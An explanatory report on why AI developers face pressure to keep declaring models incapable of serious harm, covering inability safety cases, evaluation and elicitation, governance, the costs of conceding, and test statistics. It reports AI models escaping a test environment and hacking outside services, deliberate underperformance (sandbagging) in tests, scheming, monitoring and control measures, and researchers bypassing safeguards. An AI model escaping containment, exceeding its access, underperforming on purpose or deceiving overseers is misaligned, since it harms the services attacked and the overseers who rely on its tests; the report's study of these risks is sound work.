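# Pressure on AI developers to keep declaring their models incapable of serious harm

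## What an inability conclusion is and who decides it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could contribute to deaths or economic damage on a very large scale, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. An inability conclusion is a company's finding that a model lacks such an ability, when the company gives that finding as the reason the model is safe to use or release. The company reaches this conclusion about its own product, mostly through tests that its own staff design and run, and the opposite conclusion would cost it money, delay its work and weaken its market position.

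In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework. A safety framework is a policy that sets capability thresholds in advance and lays out what follows when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due, such as misuse filters, monitoring, limits on access, or tighter security for the model's files. A determination is the developer's formal decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. The determination is a concession if the developer decides that the model has reached the threshold, or that it can no longer rule this out.

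### The inability argument

In other dangerous industries, an operator writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to advanced AI and sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds. A developer who argues from inability claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A developer who argues from control claims that the system could not cause one under the restrictions placed on it. For example, the system might be able to develop a weapon with free use of the internet, but monitoring would stop it. A developer who argues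 from trustworthiness accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. Deference is for systems too complex for people to judge, and it relies on AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers to vouch for the other AI systems. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models became more capable.

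Inability came first because it is easier to argue than control or trustworthiness. To argue control, a developer has to show that its restrictions hold against people trying to get around them. To argue trustworthiness, it has to show how a model will behave in untested situations. If a model cannot find a flaw in a power company's software, it hardly matters whether its refusals hold up or what its goals are. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls inability the simplest and best understood argument of its kind, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the alternatives still lacked well-established methods. Companies also relied on inability in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that "until now" its models' own limitations had given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy.

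Nobody in this literature expected the inability argument to last. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that inability and control both require the model's capabilities to stay below some line, so both should eventually fail. OpenAI has already judged that one of its models crossed such a line. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached Critical, the higher of its two cyber thresholds. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had decided that Astra had reached Critical.

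A developer may still rely on inability arguments after a concession. If it has two thresholds, it can concede that a model has reached the lower one, which OpenAI calls High, and still maintain that the model cannot reach the upper one. A case built on safeguards also usually contains some claim of inability, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. For example, the developer has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm on its own initiative.

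### From a threat to a score

Goemans and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote out a full inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with the broad claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then split it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence. They also mark "defeaters", the places where a claim could fail despite the evidence.

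The developer first chooses which threats to consider. Goemans and colleagues separate novel kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, from conventional ones. For novel attacks, the evidence is a plan to monitor the model after release, revise the argument when needed, and take the model offline in an emergency. They list a defeater, or reason the plan might fail, which is that developers have strong incentives not to pull a model from the market. They break conventional attacks into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They look for the easiest risk models because a model that is no help with the least demanding attack is unlikely to be much help with a harder one.

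The threshold in the example is that the model must not lift the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. The companies' cyber thresholds are higher and harder to define precisely. OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its equivalent threshold at a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. No test measures expected harm directly, so somebody has to decide which test result to use as a proxy for it.

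A rule-out test is chosen because a model that fails it presumably lacks the dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To interpret a score, the developer needs experiments or expert estimates of how non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search. One reason to doubt the result is that evaluators may have incentives to pick tasks that the model does badly on, possibly because of commercial pressure to release.

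The testers then try to get the model's best possible performance, which is called elicitation. The most demanding version involves refining the prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, adding software that lets it work through many steps (scaffolding), and training it further on examples of the task. The testers repeat this on a practice set until further attempts stop improving the results. Elicitation takes less effort when the testers are considering a weak attacker than a strong one. A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical in 2024, but by October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, had a subsection on deliberate underperformance in its chemical and biological tests.

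Scoring yields the narrowest claim in the argument, for instance that the model did no better than the apprentice baseline on the flaw-finding exercises. Interpretation extends that claim to "cannot help a non-expert attack infrastructure" and then to "no unacceptable cyber risk". Each step depends on premises that the score cannot establish. Goemans and colleagues simply assume a few of these premises, including that they have thought of all the key ways in which testing can understate ability. Clymer and colleagues add that the testers must be about as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies. They expect this to be hard to justify, because users will build scaffolding that no tester thought of.

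The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the realism of the tests, the placing of the threshold and possible sandbagging then start to matter. But a determination is a yes or a no, and doesn't express that confidence. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own claims and suggest attaching probabilities to them. Without something similar, an outsider can't tell a "no" with a wide margin from a "no" with almost none.

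### Who decides

Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the argument has already settled how much risk is acceptable, and they suggest that outsiders validate the risk models, the choice of tasks and the record of elicitation. In practice the company does nearly all of this itself, and outsiders mostly take part at its invitation. The table shows who does what under OpenAI's framework, Google's, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors.

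| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and thresholds | Staff write the threat models; an internal Safety Advisory Group approves them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them in consultation with the Trust | The company; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |
| Testing and elicitation | Staff; outside evaluators if OpenAI sees a need and finds it feasible | Internal experts; outside parties "as appropriate" | Staff, with some independent outside testing |
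| Interpretation | Safety Advisory Group, from a Capabilities Report | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report and collect comments on it | Internal and outside experts "as needed" |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Check on the decision | A board committee can review it; the board can reverse it | Board and Trust receive it afterwards; in one case they must approve it | None named |
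| Publication | Results for major releases, with redactions | Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions | Safety reports such as the one on Gemini 4 Argon |

Developers also publish a system card with a new model, a document that reports its safety tests and determinations.

A finding that a model lacks dangerous capabilities has often been enough to allow its release. Google states the rule most plainly. If a model has reached none of Google's capability levels, the company deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities that a severe scenario requires. At OpenAI, if a model scores below marks the company set in advance for its automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release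 if the model was far enough from the thresholds or if the company had put a stronger tier of protections, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not protect a model adequately before the model reached the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and must now produce Risk Reports whether or not it determines that a model has reached a threshold.

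The internal checks are weaker than a list of committees suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, and can decide without the group. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does the testing, in July. OpenAI denies this. Google does not name the person or body that decides. Its framework's governance section is one short paragraph, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, fairly criticizes as thin.

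Anthropic has gone furthest in providing for outside review, but with an odd gap. Review is mandatory when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic concludes that the model has not crossed it, outside review of the reasoning behind that conclusion is not required. The Trust can still ask for a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

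A stake in the answer can influence decisions at almost any step in this process. Staff decide which threats to examine and how to word the threshold. They pick the tasks, set the human baseline, and decide how many weeks to spend on elicitation. Someone judges whether a failed run shows a limit of the model or a broken test, and whether a high score reflects real ability. The company chooses whether to commission more evidence and whether to allow outside review. Executives make the determination with a launch date in mind, then decide what to publish and when. After release, someone decides whether new evidence is strong enough to reopen the question.

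### Motivated retention

Motivated retention means keeping a conclusion, even as the evidence for it weakens, because giving it up would have bad consequences for whoever holds it. Suppose that cybersecurity apprentices solve 50 of the 100 exercises in a company's test and its new model solves 20. The inability conclusion is well supported. Three months later, outsiders have built better scaffolding, and the model solves 45 with it. The company plans to launch the following week. It notes that 45 is still less than 50 and keeps its conclusion. A tester with no stake in the answer would probably no longer treat the matter as settled. If the company still does because of the launch, this is motivated retention.

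It need not involve a lie. The developer would be lying if its staff had privately concluded that the model worked at apprentice level and announced the opposite. In the example, every published number can be correct and everyone involved can be sincere. The conclusion that the model is useless to a non-expert attacking a water company may even be true, but the developer no longer has good grounds for being so sure.

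Honest error is harder to separate from motivated error. If someone mistyped the apprentices' baseline, or nobody had heard of the new scaffolding, the consequences of the other answer played no part, and one would expect a correction once the mistake was found. Underestimates favour release, but a run of them is poor evidence of motive on its own, because capability tests lean towards "no" even when the tester has no stake in the result. Testers miss an ability more often than they credit a model with one it lacks, and OpenAI itself treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. A developer's response once someone raises a doubt is better evidence. It may test again or lower its stated confidence, or it may find a new reason for the old answer.

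Real cases can be ambiguous even then. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, close to what it would have had to produce if it had conceded the point. Anthropic kept its conclusion on weaker support, but it disclosed the weakness and did part of what the opposite conclusion would have required.

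## What conceding a dangerous capability costs a developer

A developer that concedes a dangerous capability has to build and test safeguards it could otherwise have skipped, before release and sometimes before training continues. It then pays to run them for as long as it sells the model. Some customers get a worse product or none at all. The concession also draws government attention, and rivals may sell their models while the developer is still working on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for some of these burdens but no total.

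### OpenAI's bill for Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, which took no part in the hack, might have reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to both events, so only part of the burden of that response resulted from the concession about Astra.

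The most visible consequence was that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused part of its development over safety. On 18 August OpenAI cited both Astra and Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down, but by 1 September it was describing the two weeks as a pause after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. OpenAI would probably have paused even if it had said that Astra lacked the dangerous capability.

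OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. This delay is harder to attribute to conceding the capability. The larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, but the company was waiting for stricter training environments, which it also wanted because of the hack.

Monitoring is the best-measured burden. Detectors that need little compute read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, which is the compute used to run the model rather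 than update it. If a training run uses 70% of its compute to generate attempts, monitoring adds about 14% to the run's total.

OpenAI would also require most of this monitoring without the concession. It requires it for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High, whenever it trains or tests the model with tools. The Astra finding extended the requirement to everything else Astra does with tools.

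| Cost | Size or duration | What OpenAI ties it to |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each run passed a check | Hugging Face |
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Both on 18 August; Hugging Face on 1 September |
| Holding the largest planned run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Monitoring tool use in training and tests | About 20% of the inference compute monitored | Both; applies to GPT-5.6 Sol and above |
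| Monitoring all other Astra work with tools | No separate figure | Astra finding |
| Strictest isolation for Astra, and a halt to work that fell short | "A significant number" of workloads still paused on 18 August | Astra finding |
| Later release and restricted access to cyber abilities | Several weeks for the delay; no end date for the restriction | Astra finding |

The only dollar estimate is for investigating the hack. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million of compute on it. The costs of stricter security follow most clearly from the Astra concession, but OpenAI named no sum for them, reporting only "great cost and delays to frontier research".

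Customers bear some of the burden too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to security. A ChatGPT user can review a paused task and continue it, but a task sent through the API stops. This most affects businesses that run Astra unattended inside their own products.

### Locks and filters under ASL-3

Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, applying its ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological or other mass-casualty weapon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company added. An employee who needs access to the model's files must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval,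 and the access expires. Limits on outgoing data are meant to make copying such large files slow enough for someone to notice. About 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range that its standard anticipated.

The concession accounts for only part of this. Many of the controls are ordinary practice at companies with valuable secrets, and Anthropic would have wanted to protect its models from theft even if the models could do nothing dangerous.

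The misuse filters are easier to attribute. These are separate, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block answers on a narrow range of weapons-related subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), published three months before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that a research version increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, although the difference was not statistically significant in the 5,000 conversations sampled. An earlier prototype had refused so much and used so much computing power that Anthropic doubted it would be practical. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 filters themselves to add a "moderate" overhead but gave no number.

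Anthropic also had to decide who should be exempt, because some legitimate scientists need answers that the filters block. It set up a process to vet organisations, lift particular restrictions for those it approved, and keep monitoring them.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the general market. Fortune (2026) called this "an unusual stance" for a company worth around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants pay $25 per million tokens (pieces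 of text) sent to the model and $125 per million that it produces.

The $100 million overstates the cash cost, since the credits buy a service that Anthropic supplies at a price it sets itself. The larger loss was presumably two months of general sales, from April until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Nobody outside the company can tell how large those sales would have been. Its revenue kept growing without them. AllMind's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* puts annualized revenue at $30 billion around the time of the restriction, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts it at $47 billion in May. Anthropic may also have been unable to make some of the forgone sales. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, relayed suspicions that it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.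 Anthropic maintains that its only motive was safety.

Ending the restriction required more spending and lost Anthropic some goodwill. In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, but at launch the filters caught most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have triggered them far more often. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, including that of customers who previously had agreements that it would store nothing.

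*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for better filters would have delayed general release by weeks or months, and explains that Anthropic chose instead to block almost all biology so that users outside biology could have the model. A developer that concedes a dangerous capability can therefore choose between launching late with precise filters and launching early with crude ones that annoy part of its market.

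Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days later.

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the researchers' technique over 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

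Some critics thought Anthropic had brought its trouble with the government on itself by calling the model dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect some government to believe it. The argument has some merit, because a breach of the safeguards matters only if the model behind them is dangerous, and Anthropic had publicly said it was. But the government was already in a bitter dispute with the company over military contracts, so the case is a poor guide to how it would treat another developer. OpenAI had a milder experience. Its GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July, according to the newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

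The shutdown also gave rivals a chance to win customers. MarketScale pointed out that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on schedule on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. The amount of business that moved is not public. At the revenue rate Anthropic reported in May, each 1% of revenue lost over nineteen days would have been about $24 million. Forrester's *Total Recall* suggests that the immediate damage was limited because few companies had yet built anything important on Fable. A longer suspension, or one that came after customers had done so, would be worse.

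### Why the cost depends on rivals

Suppose that company A is four weeks ahead of company B with a similar model. A's tests suggest that its model may have crossed a dangerous capability threshold, and the safeguards would take six weeks to build. If A still declares the model incapable of serious harm, it has the only model of that quality on the market for four weeks. If A concedes and B does not, B launches two weeks before A, and some of A's customers leave. If B also concedes and needs six weeks, A still launches four weeks before B. Both companies then lose six weeks of sales of the new model, but neither loses customers to the other because of the delay.

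How much A loses by being honest therefore depends partly on what B does, and A may have to choose before it knows. The loss also depends on the size of A's lead. If A were six months ahead, the same six weeks would use up less than a quarter of its lead, and B would not overtake it. If A were only four weeks ahead, even a fairly short delay could change who launches first.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives a lead on benchmarks a half-life of six to twelve months, so each month of delay uses up between 6 and 11% of the remaining lead. PitchBook adds that the costs of switching suppliers last longer than a benchmark lead. A business that has built Anthropic's coding tool into its daily work will not leave over a few weeks' delay, so a delay does less harm to an established supplier. But switching costs also make a customer who does leave expensive to win back.

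Developers say that competition affects these decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It argued that others could move ahead of a developer that stopped to build safety measures, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A former Anthropic employee told the Wall Street Journal that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI.

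OpenAI paused in August despite competition, four days after Anthropic announced that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. He also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. In the example above, such coordination would mean that B waits too, so A would lose less by conceding.

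### Greenblatt's argument about high-assurance safety cases

Conceding a dangerous capability has so far meant weeks of delay and some tens of percent of compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that the burden would become prohibitive for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. For such AI, he wanted a "high-assurance" safety case, an auditable argument that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was very low, perhaps below 0.25%. He thought companies had less than a 20% chance of producing one if they built such AI within four years, and that no company would hold back on its own for lack of one.

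The first half of his argument is technical. The company would have to protect the model from the best-resourced hacking operations of the most capable states, which he thought infeasible in four years without crippling the company's productivity. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while pursuing other goals. He thought there was about a 15% chance that all the evidence would turn out well, and even then he could imagine lowering his estimate of the probability of scheming only to about 3%. Restrictions on the model would have to cut the risk about another twelvefold to reach 0.25%. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold cut could not be achieved without an unacceptable burden. Help from earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of research, but most of it would come from systems powerful enough to need a safety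 case themselves.

Greenblatt also claims that companies have incentives not to pause for long enough to solve these problems. Such a pause would take many years, after which the company could no longer compete seriously. Its leaders would also tend to believe that they were more responsible than their rivals and that the world was safer with them ahead. Greenblatt partly agrees, and would not want a notably responsible company to pause in most such circumstances. He expected companies to accept only short delays and to spend a small or moderate share of their resources on safety.

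Events since then fit this forecast fairly well. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, restarted its largest run within the month, and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient under its own framework without publishing a probability of catastrophe. Greenblatt also noted in 2025 that few companies had publicly said it might ever be good to slow down for safety. This has changed, and OpenAI slowed down before its main rival did. But a two-week pause is a very small part of what he thought a company would refuse to do, and the Astra case tests a much lower standard than his.

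The technical half relies on personal estimates, as he makes clear, and a reader who already thinks scheming is unlikely would reach a different answer. He also discounted strong government action. The Fable order showed that a government can take a leading model off the market in an evening, although an order against one company does not make its rivals wait.

His argument also doesn't show that conceding today's thresholds is ruinous. A company can build filters against misuse within months, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But he does give a reason to expect the stakes to rise. If a developer had to stop until it could make a high-assurance case, admitting that it could no longer call its model incapable of serious harm could delay it by years, giving it a strong reason not to. If it expected to carry on regardless, as he predicts, the admission would do it much less harm. Anthropic's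 retreat from its promise to pause therefore probably made it easier for the company to concede, while removing much of what a concession was supposed to achieve.

### One-off and recurring costs

Some of these costs are one-off and others recur. Launch delays and paused runs are temporary, and engineers only have to isolate the research systems once. Designing a filter and setting up a process to vet customers are also mostly one-off expenses. But the developer has to keep paying for security staff, continuing checks on exempt customers, and the computing power for filters and monitors, and the filters keep refusing some harmless requests. The competitive loss can be brief or lasting. The missed sales from a two-week delay end when the model launches, but a customer who has rebuilt its systems around another company's model may be gone for years.

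The recurring costs have fallen steeply where developers have had time to work on them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic cut the extra compute for its filters from 23.7% to about 1%. Anthropic first had the filter check each answer together with its question, which more than halved successful attacks but raised compute by 50%. It then added a detector that sends only suspicious exchanges to that filter. The detector needs little compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic reported for the original.

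Anthropic also loosened Fable 5's biology filter. Within two months of launch, the filter was diverting about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests, though professional researchers in fields such as virology were still largely shut out. Anthropic has also widened access to its less restricted models. Vetted security teams and life scientists can now apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 and $40 per million tokens. That is about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April, though cheaper computing may explain much of the drop.

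By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had built similar protections, with detectors that read the model's internal activity and a vetting programme for customers who need its cyber abilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had begun to draft a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. A developer is less likely to lose customers annoyed by its filters once the other leading models have filters too. But these savings apply only to protections that developers have already learned to build. Monitoring its own models during training is a newer task, and OpenAI's overhead for it was still roughly 20% in August.

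## How a stake in the answer changes a judgement under doubt

Developers rarely know whether a model has a dangerous ability. They must decide whether to launch it based on test results they have some doubts about. What they stand to lose by conceding that it has the ability can affect that decision even if they estimate the probability correctly, because they may prefer to take the risk. It can also bias the estimate, if staff look harder for flaws in results they don't want.

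### The probability at which conceding pays

Users of weather forecasts face a similar choice. *Predictability and economic value* traces a simple model of it back to the early twentieth century. A road authority can pay C to grit a road, or do nothing and lose L if ice forms. If the chance of ice is 5%, doing nothing costs 5% of L on average, so gritting saves money only if C is less than that. More generally, protection is worth buying when the probability of the bad event exceeds C/L.

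C is what a developer would lose by conceding that its model has a capability. L is what it would lose, on average, by denying a capability the model does have. That average must include the cases in which nobody misuses the model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that conceding would cost a company $200 million in safeguards and lost sales, while a wrong denial would cost it $2 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs. C/L is then 10%, so the company does best financially by conceding only if it thinks the capability is more than 10% likely. But if the same mistake would cost society as a whole $100 billion, and L is set to that figure, the company should concede at any probability above 0.2%.

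When the probability is between 0.2% and 10%, the developer and the public want different answers. At 3%, conceding the capability costs $200 million and saves the company an expected $60 million, but it saves society an expected $3 billion. A company that estimated the probability perfectly could still deny the capability out of financial interest.

The model is crude because it assumes that safeguards are completely effective and uses the same C for everyone. If safeguards prevented only half of the loss, both thresholds would double. C should also differ between the company and the public. When a customer leaves for a rival, the company loses but the public mostly doesn't, and the company ignores the harm to people who have to wait for a useful AI model.

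Still, the calculation helps explain why competition matters. If a rival's launch raised the cost of conceding to $600 million, the company's threshold would rise from 10% to 30%, although the AI model would be no less dangerous. A larger possible disaster lowers the company's threshold only until the loss is big enough to bankrupt it. If the social loss were ten times as large, the public would want a concession at 0.02%, but a company that would already be bankrupt would have no further financial reason to concede.

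Safety frameworks don't contain this formula, and they generally don't specify how improbable a capability must be before a developer can rule it out. The developer's financial interest can therefore affect the answer without anyone breaking a written rule.

### What a run of failures can exclude

Suppose a model would succeed at a test task in a fraction p of attempts. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a success rate of p at 95% confidence, the developer needs that chance to be 5% or less, which requires

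n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Ruling out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without a single success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives figures of 2,995 attempts for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If none of n patients has had a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 30 operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of 10%.

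Even ruling out a 1% success rate may not be very reassuring. An attacker who succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 299. If the task is to break into a computer and the attacker can see when it has worked, 299 attempts may take little effort. A 1% success rate is much less useful if each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent, equally likely to succeed and correctly scored. Test questions are often not independent, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 questions per template and a correlation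 of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 299 questions carry roughly as much information as 88 independent ones.

Outsiders often can't make this correction from published results. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one early zero or near-zero result from each of several developers and found that they had counted different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs at a single task. Anthropic counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges with 5 to 30 attempts at each. None of these counts can simply go into the formula as n. The selection was too narrow to show how developers usually report, but it shows why "0%" can mean very little without an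 explanation.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turn the problem into a formal test. The developer names a success rate that would be too high, then asks whether the results are good enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. A model can pass despite a few successes, but it needs more trials. To exclude a rate of 1%, for instance, a developer would need 299 trials with no successes or 473 with one. The method also shows how likely a harmless model is to pass, which matters because requiring zero successes can fail a harmless model. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would get through 299 trials without a success only 22% of the time. Its developer would often see an isolated success and be tempted to explain it away.

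Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also suggest checking the evidence after every trial and stopping once it is strong enough either way, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But testing for several capabilities requires more trials. A developer that runs ten separate tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a capability absent, could have up to a 40% chance of making at least one mistake if the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to lower the allowed chance of error in each test to 0.5%, which raises the number of trials per test from 299 to 528. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the accompanying safety claims.

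To estimate the probability that a model is harmless, the developer has to combine the test result with what it already knew, for example that the model's predecessor nearly passed or that the model has become much better at related work. A 95% confidence level from the test does not mean a 95% probability that the model is harmless. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using prior knowledge openly and warns that a cautious-looking 95% bound can backfire when someone uses it to make a decision.

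Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, and an 80% chance that it can't do the task at all. After 299 straight failures, the 20% falls to about 1.2%. In the invented example above, that is low enough for the company to deny the capability but about six times too high for the public. Given its financial interest, the company would have been satisfied after 81 failures, while the public would want 481. A stake in the answer can therefore affect when a developer thinks it has tested enough, even if it interprets every result correctly.

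### Why more trials don't set an upper bound

All these numbers describe how a model performs with one set of tools and prompts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound, because better elicitation may turn a failure into a success. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of one type. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. More trials with the old scaffolding would have made the 5% estimate more precise without revealing that the model could do better.

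Elicitation is a separate problem from sample size, and *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers do too little elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Some conclusions that a model is incapable of serious harm can still have some basis. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can in principle draw out more of a model's abilities than amateur attackers can, since testers can use versions without safety training and train them further on dangerous tasks. This advantage disappears if someone steals the model's files, and it is much harder to establish against a government's hackers. It also doesn't help with a model that acts on its own and uses abilities its testers never found.

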